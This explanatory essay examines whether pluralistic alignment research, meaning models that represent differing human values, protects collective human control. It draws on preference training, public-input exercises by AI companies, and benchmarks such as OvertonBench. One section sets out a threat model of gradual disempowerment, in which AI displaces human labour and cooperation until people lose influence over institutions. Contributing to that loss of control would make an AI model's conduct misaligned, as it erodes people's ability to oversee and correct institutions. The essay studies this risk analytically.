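# Does pluralistic alignment research protect collective human control?

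## What are pluralistic alignment and collective human control?

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent or serve people with differing values. It is part of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and it starts from the fact that those values conflict. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Collective control is a political concept meaning the ability of a society's members to act together to change what its institutions and AI systems do. People exercised it, well or badly, long before language models existed. Whether more pluralistic models would represent people accurately is a separate question from whether they would help people keep collective control as AI takes over work, decisions and culture.

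### How preference training removes disagreement

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next word in a large body of text. The resulting model imitates many kinds of writers and makes a poor assistant, so developers add a second phase, post-training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The annotators' choices stand in for "human preferences" in general, but project managers and paying clients frequently decide which values the annotators should put first, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and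 colleagues, 2026).

Disagreement among annotators disappears in two steps. First, the reward model gives each answer a single number, so an answer that 55 percent of annotators prefer scores only a little higher than its rival. Then optimization magnifies the gap. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets out the standard result that the ideal trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to π(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)), where π is the model before this stage, r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.2, which is roughly the gap a 55–45 split produces under the usual way of fitting rewards. At β = 1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 55 percent of the time. At β = 10, it does so 88 percent of the time, and at β = 20,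 98 percent, so users almost never see the answer that 45 percent of annotators prefer.

For many purposes this is harmless or even useful, since a system that has to act must settle on something. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that on contested questions the method treats human variation as noise when it is information. *Position*, a roadmap for the field, gave pluralistic alignment the three definitions that most later work uses.

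### The three forms

Overton pluralism means that a model presents all the reasonable answers to a contested question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if the evidence for it is conclusive or if nearly everyone accepts it, whatever their background. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. A model can do this in a single long reply that covers the whole set.

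Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully takes on a perspective or set of values when someone asks it to. The model receives a question x and an attribute a, which might be a value, a school of thought or a culture. It succeeds if its response M(x,a) follows from that attribute.

Distributional pluralism means that, for any question, a model gives each answer with the same probability as a randomly picked member of a chosen population would.

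In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) apply the same question to all three kinds of model: should the city expand car-free streets? Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep access as it is. Suppose also that someone asks each kind of model the question a hundred times.

- The Overton-pluralistic model gives much the same reply every time, and each reply lays out all three positions.
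- The steerably pluralistic model depends on the instruction. If the user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority in all hundred replies, and may well end up recommending exemptions. A user who puts clean air first gets a different hundred.
- The distributionally pluralistic model recommends broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions about 30 times and the present arrangement about 20 times. Anyone who asks only once hears one view.

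A model cannot provide all these forms of pluralism at once. For example, a reply that presents three positions does not reflect the share of residents who hold each one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the forms may conflict and suit different uses. A simulated opinion poll needs the distributional form, while a person who wants advice is probably better served by the Overton form.

Each definition also requires someone to make a choice. The Overton form needs a boundary for what counts as reasonable, and if developers draw it too wide, the model gives fringe claims a false balance with well-supported ones. The steerable form needs a list of permitted attributes, and a broad attribute ("answer as a Japanese person would") invites stereotypes. The distributional form needs a reference population, the group of people whose views the model is meant to match, and the model reproduces that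 group's common prejudices. The choice of population matters because a model can match a combined population while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, one group favours an option by 80 to 20 and another group of equal size opposes it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the combined population perfectly.

Of the three forms, researchers have worked least on Overton pluralism. Among papers up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 that stated both a pluralistic aim and a real human group to check it against. Some papers pursued more than one aim, so there were 38 entries in total: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton.

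### What alignment training did to pluralism

In the 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also tested their suspicion that ordinary alignment training was reducing distributional pluralism. Pretraining pushes a model to produce answers about as often as they occur in its data, and so in rough proportion to the people who wrote them, but preference training does not. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on surveys from many countries, and from a 120-item personality inventory to models from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families before and after alignment training. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's spread of answers and the human spread, where zero is a perfect match.

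Alignment training increased the distance in almost every case. Gemma's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and on the personality items it rose from 0.29 to 0.56. GPT-3's distance fell on the personality items, but the researchers could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models OpenAI offered were the same model before and after alignment training. Even the pretrained models did not closely match the public. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, closer than any of the models came to either group.

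Those models are now several generations old, but *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in newer ones. It compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of them records of human answers. The tuned version matched the target spread less well in 20 of 21 comparisons, with the exception of a task about random draws from an urn. The same team then devised a form of post-training that uses many samples from varied distributions instead of single best answers. It improved on the pretrained model in 10 of the 21 comparisons and tied in another 10, so a worse match is not an inevitable result of further training. However, the resulting models generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on standard tests of capability. Other evidence also shows that post-training does not always worsen the match.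 *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that it brought OLMo 2, a fully open model family, closer to the answers in the World Values Survey, but moved its uncorrected answers further from respondents in two other survey collections.

A model can match the population less closely without leaving out any views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked Llama 2 short, controversial yes-or-no questions before and after alignment training. They collected five replies to each question and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The original model mostly answered yes or no, in replies averaging 37 words, while the aligned model mostly gave both sides, in replies averaging 412 words. Alignment had therefore reduced distributional pluralism but added a degree of Overton pluralism. The content that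 the aligned model left out tended to be unhelpful or irrelevant. Lake and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent loss of diversity came from quality control and from combining several answers into one.

That could be a good trade for someone asking about car-free streets. But the test was coarse. A reply counted as "both" if it presented two sides of a binary question, even if it left out other reasonable positions or treated some unfairly.

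A later paper, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), tracked the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 tasks. In the models trained for step-by-step reasoning, the variety of meaning across repeated replies fell by 78 percent on PRISM, a dataset used to test value pluralism. This was one of the steepest falls in the study. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones. Narrowing made up 83 percent of the loss on a test of following instructions but 38 percent on a coding test. Contested questions matter most for pluralistic alignment, but they have no answer key, so researchers can't make the same separation for them. The 78 percent figure is also hard to interpret because the measure compares replies with one another, so a model that presented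 every side in every reply would also score badly.

The evidence on steering is more worrying. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism against collectivism. That side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers, as expected, but the models also became worse at following the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. Few of these failures were outright refusals. In most, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view, and training them further on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. Real post-training mixes many aims and is seldom this one-sided, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in commercially developed models, where instruction tuning made the models significantly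 less accurate at adapting to new people and tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in only 7.

Developers can therefore lose pluralism without intending to, and in several cases researchers have found ways to recover it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes how to train a single small model to give Overton-style replies directly. This research makes progress on what models say, while the worry about collective control is about what happens to a society when models begin to do its work.

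### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Their scenario needs no sudden takeover and no AI system that seeks power. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, shape our collective future. At present they broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
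2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
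5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen another. A company can turn wealth into influence over regulation, and then turn favourable regulation into more wealth.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme case they could not secure their own survival.

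The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exert explicit influence on purpose, but they also have implicit influence because institutions need them, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the economy, people exert explicit influence when they boycott a company, go on strike or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. Their implicit influence is larger, because firms mostly employ people to make things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, strikes lose their force, wages stop being the main way money reaches consumers, and firms have less reason to make what consumers want.

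Schools, critics and content moderators explicitly control culture. There is also an implicit control, because ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its community tended to vanish with it, which put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting ideology could be. That limit no longer applies once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves.

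Elections are the explicit way citizens control the state. But governments also depend on taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and police officers, any of whom may stall or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar revenue and can be less answerable to their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from autonomous weapons would depend on its citizens even less. On this account, replacing lost wages with public payments from AI profits could weaken citizens' control further, because they would rely on the state for income while it no longer needed their taxes or labor.

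Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". Researchers call this goal intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants. Every system in a tax office could do exactly what its operators asked, and the office would still need fewer people and have less reason to listen to them. Competitive pressure to hand over decisions would drive this process even if no one wanted the result. The claim does not by itself rule out pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve a wide range of people and not only whoever designed or operates the system. But pluralistic alignment would have to do more than represent people's views, because a model can represent taxpayers' views perfectly and still replace the clerks whose cooperation gave the public influence over the office.

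The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms backed by historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. Rentier states are suggestive evidence, but an oil-rich government still needs human police and officials, so the comparison cannot show what happens when that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the degree of disempowerment is hard to measure, partly because there is no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. The argument does establish that getting an AI system to behave as someone wishes is different from keeping a society answerable to its members, although people easily confuse the two.

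### Collective control and responsiveness

Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system aligned when it gives people what they want, but control requires more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must also be able to reset those goals, and to pursue them by repeatedly sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. On this view, people can be in control without directing every AI system, much as a shepherd need not command each sheep. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

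Collective control, as defined at the start, applies this idea to a society and its institutions. It is a capacity, so people can have it without using it all the time. It also comes in degrees, and people can have it at one level but not at another. A town's residents may have no say over the software that times their traffic lights but still be able to dismiss the council that bought it.

A capacity is hard to observe, but responsiveness offers a rough test for it. Responsiveness is how much an outcome, o, changes when what people collectively want, p, changes and everything else stays the same. This definition is counterfactual, like a classic definition of power by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who measured one person's power over another by how much the first can change what the other would otherwise have done.

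The car-free streets example shows how responsiveness differs from matching public opinion. Suppose an automated planning system expands the streets with exemptions, as most residents want. A year later, after a run of accidents, most residents want a broad expansion. If the system keeps its policy and nobody can change it, its responsiveness is zero, and it was zero even in the first year, when the policy matched majority opinion. A council that got the policy wrong at first and changed it after losing an election would match opinion less well but have a better claim to be under the residents' control.

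People often choose to prevent a temporary majority from changing some matters, such as basic rights, so more responsiveness is not always better. Such limits are compatible with collective control as long as people can still revise them through a slower, more demanding process.

High responsiveness can also overstate how much control people have. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) discusses Dahl's definition alongside two other accounts of power from political science. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that the powerful can control the agenda by keeping an option from being considered at all. Steven Lukes added that they can shape what people want, which is harder to detect because the people affected report no grievance. Residents who may choose only between two versions of the same street plan have little control, even if the city always follows their choice.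 They also have little control if the planning system first persuades them to want exemptions and then grants them.

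## Does having one's views represented in a model give one control over outcomes?

Representing people's views in a model does not by itself give them control over outcomes, because representation concerns only what the model outputs. Suppose the automated planning system in the car-free streets example models the residents perfectly. It can lay out every reasonable position, argue from any of them on request, and reproduce the exact split of opinion, so it passes all three tests of pluralism. The residents still have no control over their streets unless someone has to act on what the system reports, or they can change the system or dismiss the people who run it.

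### What the agenda promised

Sorensen and colleagues, who defined the three forms, did not claim that pluralism would let the public govern the models or the institutions that use them. Their stated goal was to argue for clearer and more pluralistic approaches, not to settle exactly to whom or to what developers should align models. Their practical reasons included that users want to customize their tools and that a general-purpose system needs testing against more than one objective. They also argued that many societies value pluralism for its own sake and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

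"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" comes closest to addressing this question with its proposal to test models against a "jury", which it offers as a concrete approach to democratic alignment. The tester chooses a population, estimates the score j that each of its n members would give an answer, and combines the scores with a welfare function. One family of functions is w = ((1/n) · Σ j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), where a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. Suppose three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. At α = 0 the function is an ordinary average, and the first answer wins by 6.3 to 5. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, and the second answer wins by 5 to 1.

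This method doesn't require the jurors to choose α, or even to know that they are on a jury, because developers can train a model to predict each person's scores. Sorensen and colleagues would prefer human annotators to validate the results, and they leave open who should be on the jury. Developers who use this method have to state whom they are representing and how they trade one person off against another, which is better than a hidden average but gives the jurors no authority.

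Companies have claimed that public input does more than represent people's views. Anthropic's policy note *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says that putting public input into models increases accountability as well as representation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour takes shape. These claims are a fair standard for judging the companies' own exercises, but not for judging a paper about definitions and benchmarks.

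### What control requires

Chin and colleagues list two requirements for control beyond the ability to reset goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. First, people need enough ways to act to deal with whatever gets in the way. In cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, this is called requisite variety, and it includes how often and how forcefully people can intervene. Second, the parts of the system they rely on must pursue goals compatible with theirs.

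A pluralistic model mostly helps with sensing what people want. A council could use it to learn residents' views more accurately than from a public meeting that only the angriest residents attend. It may also bring the planning software's goals closer to the residents' goals. But it does not give residents a way to intervene or to reset those goals. If they can vote only every four years while the software revises the street plan every night, they lack requisite variety (enough possible responses to match the software's changes), however well the software represents their views.

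Chin and colleagues argue that people who shape a social system's conditions and incentives, and so reliably get the results they want, have imperfect but meaningful control over it. They are responding to some social theorists' doubts that anyone controls a society, including Watson and Brezovec's account, on which outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues' argument seems right for collective control, which has always worked through indirect means such as elections, budgets and laws. They add that control is always relative to someone. A mayor with a good model of public opinion may gain control over the streets without the residents gaining any.

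### Outcome and procedural pluralism

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, which is diversity in a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which is people's authority over how developers define, judge and revise the system. All three standard forms of pluralism concern outputs. People have procedural standing, in Mushkani's terms, when they can influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system rather than merely supply data.

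One of Mushkani's cases is a project to make an image generator depict more inclusive public spaces. Over two years, 30 community organizations took part. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops consolidated into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then fine-tuned the model on 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, drawn from a pool of 13,462 images. In tests on images held back from training, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model to the original more often than the reverse, although many comparisons were neutral.

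Participants helped define the criteria, which is far more participation than most AI projects allow. But the training method needed a preferred image in each pair, so the team used majority voting to turn judgments on several criteria into a single preference. If one image looks more accessible and the other safer, the method still requires a single preferred image. Mushkani points out that a neutral judgment may reflect a balanced trade-off, a lack of visual evidence or real disagreement, and that forcing it into a preference loses this information. The project's records also do not establish what say participants had over later revisions and uses of the model.

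Mushkani also distinguishes kinds of participation that organizers often treat as the same. Consultation lets people speak, and co-design gives them influence over categories or working methods. Delegated authority gives them a defined right to decide something. A veto lets them stop a release, and a right of appeal lets them require a named decision-maker to answer their objections.

The case shows that outputs can improve without a clear transfer of authority. It can't show that giving participants more authority would have produced a better model, because no comparison project gave them a veto. Mushkani also worked on all three projects the paper draws on, and acknowledges that choosing cases for their relevance risks confirming the theory.

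### Alignment relative to a principal

Whether a system is aligned also depends on whom it is supposed to serve. In economics, a principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. LaCroix (2026) applies this idea to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* and concludes that a model can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly misaligned relative to another. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is aligned without asking for whom, how well and with what downsides.

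LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. The software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police patrolled. It therefore sends more officers to heavily policed neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which then appear to confirm the forecast. A police department may think the system works well, while the residents, who are harmed by it, have the least access to ways of correcting it.

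LaCroix distinguishes a system's shareholders, who build, deploy, profit from or use it, from its stakeholders, who are affected by it. The groups often overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they do not. The shareholder category is too broad for questions of control because it includes both a casual chatbot user and the company that trains the chatbot.

The word "principal" can also mislead. In economic theory, a principal delegates a task and can set the terms of the agent's contract. LaCroix extends the term to anyone a system affects, including people who may have no control over it. A developer who adds more people's values to a model makes those people principals only in this weaker sense.

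One possible answer, which LaCroix draws from the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to seek agreement on a fair procedure instead of on values. People who lose a vote can still accept the result if they accept how it was reached. LaCroix thinks a fair procedure can reduce conflict over authority. But the system may still optimize a poor proxy for what people agreed on, and they may be unable to check whether it does. Differences in power and expertise also make a fully fair procedure hard to achieve. The procedure also needs some authority, and an organization can grant it anything from no authority to nearly full authority.

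### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for measuring that authority. Their Democracy Levels, adapted from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, describe how far a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company or a regulator, has handed decisions to a democratic process. The process might be an election, but they mostly mean assemblies in which a representative group, usually chosen by lot, studies an issue and deliberates. Their running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people.

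| Level | Role of the democratic process | How the persuasion rules come about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, unilateral | None | The company writes the rules. |
| L1, informing | Gives advice when the company asks for it, on a question the company sets | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it sees fit. |
| L2, specifying | Produces a decision that is ready to implement | The public's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria it set in advance. |
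| L3, binding | Makes the decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed remit. |
| L4, initiating | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically | A trigger set in advance, such as the planned release of a new model, starts a binding process. |
| L5, metagovernance | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Public bodies that check one another control the triggers and procedures too. |

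An organization can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can limit a binding process to, say, two years. A higher level is not automatically better, because an organization that binds itself to the results of a poor process may be stuck with a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants are representative, well informed and given time to deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

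The largest change for collective control comes between L2 and L4. At L1, a change in public opinion affects the outcome only if the company chooses to ask the public and then to act on the answer. At L3, the public can make a binding decision, but if the company never calls a second process, people can't revise that decision when they change their minds. L4 is the first level at which people can count on another chance to decide, so it is the first that reliably meets the requirement that they be able to reset their goals.

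A model can be perfectly representative at L0, because a company could infer public opinion from existing surveys and train its model to match that opinion exactly without consulting anyone. Conversely, Meta did not design its Oversight Board to be democratically representative, but the board makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, and Ovadya and colleagues place it at L4. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only inform the company's decisions.

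### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt to put public input into a language model. The company trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited members of the public to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process in detail.

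The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions, after screening out people who had never come across generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

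Huang and colleagues chose among these statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.38, while one with 90 percent in both scores 0.81. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed support from at least 72 percent of each group.

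*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the exercise as pointing towards more democratic alignment, but the process as a kind of majority rule. The majority-rule description is partly right. The formula protects a minority that votes as a bloc, because low support in either group lowers the product, but it does little for a minority spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement passes easily.

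Anthropic then trained one research model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model might refuse. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

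Much less of the public's input reached the models that people use. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that Anthropic added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights, starting with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise was arguably a move from L0 to L1. They think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it might reject them, and L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting them.

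The organizers also made many choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 opening statements, set the rules for moderation and decided how many ideas to keep. They removed the proposal that "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model had no means of doing so. Huang and colleagues describe these choices openly and published the anonymized data, so outsiders can at least check them. But the organizers also set the question, so participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not which institutions should use it or whether it should replace anyone's work.

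### OpenAI's public input, and later exercises

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI, after pilot studies with about 1,000 people, tested a complete process, from collecting views to changing the document. For this test, it recruited roughly 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

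OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said it would be less likely to change its higher-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override.

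The 80 percent figure shows that a document can largely match people's views without giving them control over it. OpenAI's staff had written the Model Spec, with some informal public feedback, and it already matched most of the participants' rankings before they gave their views. The figure may overstate how well the document matches their views, since the model that applied it had also learned from data about human preferences. Even 100 percent agreement would not have given participants any say over the next version.

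This exercise belongs at L1 under Ovadya and colleagues' definitions. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation of its work. It also acknowledges that a highly automated process may not have enough legitimacy, because people can find the automated parts hard to interpret.

More recent developments have not clearly moved either company up the scale. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that anyone at the company may propose changes and that staff from several departments approve the final text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers for feedback. Anthropic has also started a regular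 survey, the Anthropic Public Record, for which it questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. With about fifty times as many people as Collective Constitutional AI, the survey should give a far more precise picture of public attitudes, but a survey of any size can at most inform the company.

### Representation as a first step towards control

People can't control an institution that misunderstands them, so control may depend on representation. Suppose a city council has promised to follow residents' wishes and uses a language model to summarize thousands of their comments. If the model swaps the opinions of two neighbourhoods, the council will do the wrong thing while trying to keep its promise. Accuracy matters even more when AI agents negotiate or deliberate for particular people, because the agents act directly on any mistake about those people's views.

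This argument holds where people influence a decision through a model, but many of the ways people have kept control convey very little information. Voters can remove a government without explaining why. A strike can work even if the employer knows nothing else about the strikers' views. These methods work by imposing consequences, so residents who can vote out a council have some control over it even if no model represents their views.

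Better representation could weaken control in one respect. Both companies had to recruit real people to learn what the public wanted. If a model could reliably predict a jury's answers, a company would have less reason to assemble the jury. This would be a small example of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence because an institution no longer needs them. The effect is possible but so far undocumented, and a company could prevent it by requiring human approval of any change to its rules.

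Written principles have a more practical benefit. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the scattered choices of paid annotators. OpenAI similarly argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate where the boundaries should lie. A public document lets outsiders notice changes and object to them, but their objections have force only if a newspaper, court, regulator or large group of customers takes them up.

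Ovadya and colleagues offer the best defence of exercises like these, arguing that organizations and the public need to build "democratic muscle" and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A company that runs an advisory exercise learns how to recruit participants, frame questions and turn answers into rules, and it would need all of those skills before it could safely bind itself to the results. OpenAI had good reason not to make its particular results binding, because participants judged examples one at a time, without weighing one principle against another, and the company concluded that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert input.

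It does not explain why the companies remained at L1. A company can reach L2 without giving up its veto. It only has to ask for rules that are ready to use and state beforehand how and on what grounds it might reject them. It could try this on one narrow question for a limited time. Three years is a short time to build a new kind of institution, and people are still proposing designs. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its precise form for others to work out. Still, the claim that consultation leads to binding power is a prediction that neither Anthropic's exercises nor OpenAI's have yet confirmed.

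Even binding power over a model's principles would cover only some of the decisions that matter. The public could have binding power over how a chatbot discusses taxes, for example, without having any say in whether the tax office replaces its clerks with it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the California Law Review, discusses the US military's use of Claude during its strikes on Iran in 2026. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company had, but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI helps identify bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial, but think it is insufficient alone because AI companies can act faster than regulators and operate across borders. They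 intend their levels to apply to governments as well.

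## Who decides which views a model treats as reasonable?

In practice, AI developers decide, within limits that governments set. Overton pluralism requires a model to present all the reasonable answers to a question, so someone must first decide which answers are reasonable. Whoever decides has the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described, which is control over which options people consider at all. This power is easy to overlook because a reply that lays out four positions looks inclusive, and few readers will wonder whether it left out a fifth.

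The more people rely on chatbots to learn what the options are, the harder it is for supporters of a view that chatbots leave out to win others over. Leaving the view out is not censorship, because its supporters can still publish it elsewhere.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

Suppose wolves have returned to a country after a long absence, and a national survey finds five views on what to do about them:

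- 46 percent want full protection.
- 30 percent want protection, with compensation for farmers who lose animals.
- 13 percent want a licensed annual cull.
- 8 percent want farmers to be free to shoot wolves on their own land.
- 3 percent want to remove wolves from the country again.

The simplest boundary is a threshold of public support. Sorensen and colleagues' definition implies one but gives no number. A threshold of 10 percent admits three of the five views, and lowering it to 5 percent admits a fourth.

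National figures can also hide regional differences. The view with 8 percent support nationally might have 40 percent support in the mountain region where most of the wolves live. If that region has 15 percent of the population, it supplies 6 of the 8 points, and only about 2 percent of people elsewhere agree. A 10 percent national threshold would then exclude a view held by two in five of the people most affected. A regional threshold would fix this, but someone would have to decide which regions, religions or occupations get their own threshold.

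How the survey's designers group answers can matter as much as the threshold. If they treat the last two views as versions of one position, that position has 11 percent support and passes the stricter test.

Thresholds can also exclude the views of moral reformers. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and that 94 percent did in 2021. A 5 percent threshold would have excluded that view in 1958.

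Expert judgement can keep an unpopular view among those a model treats as reasonable, if the view has some evidence behind it. But most contested questions also involve value judgements, on which experts have no special authority. Ecologists can say whether culling wolves reduces attacks on sheep, but not how many sheep it is worth losing to spare a wolf.

A developer can change its rules quickly, and they apply to every conversation, but the developer has customers and regulators to please. Law has the best claim to democratic authority, at least where voters can replace the legislature and courts can review its decisions. It is also the most dangerous of the four, because a government can use it to exclude its opponents.

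### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, estimated the Overton window from the public's answers. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 questions on US political controversies and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

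An algorithm then sorted participants into groups by their votes, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The score for a question is the fraction of viewpoints in the window that the reply covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average score over all questions.

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (61 percent support) and a mixed position (about 5 percent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its support and would give this reply about 0.66.

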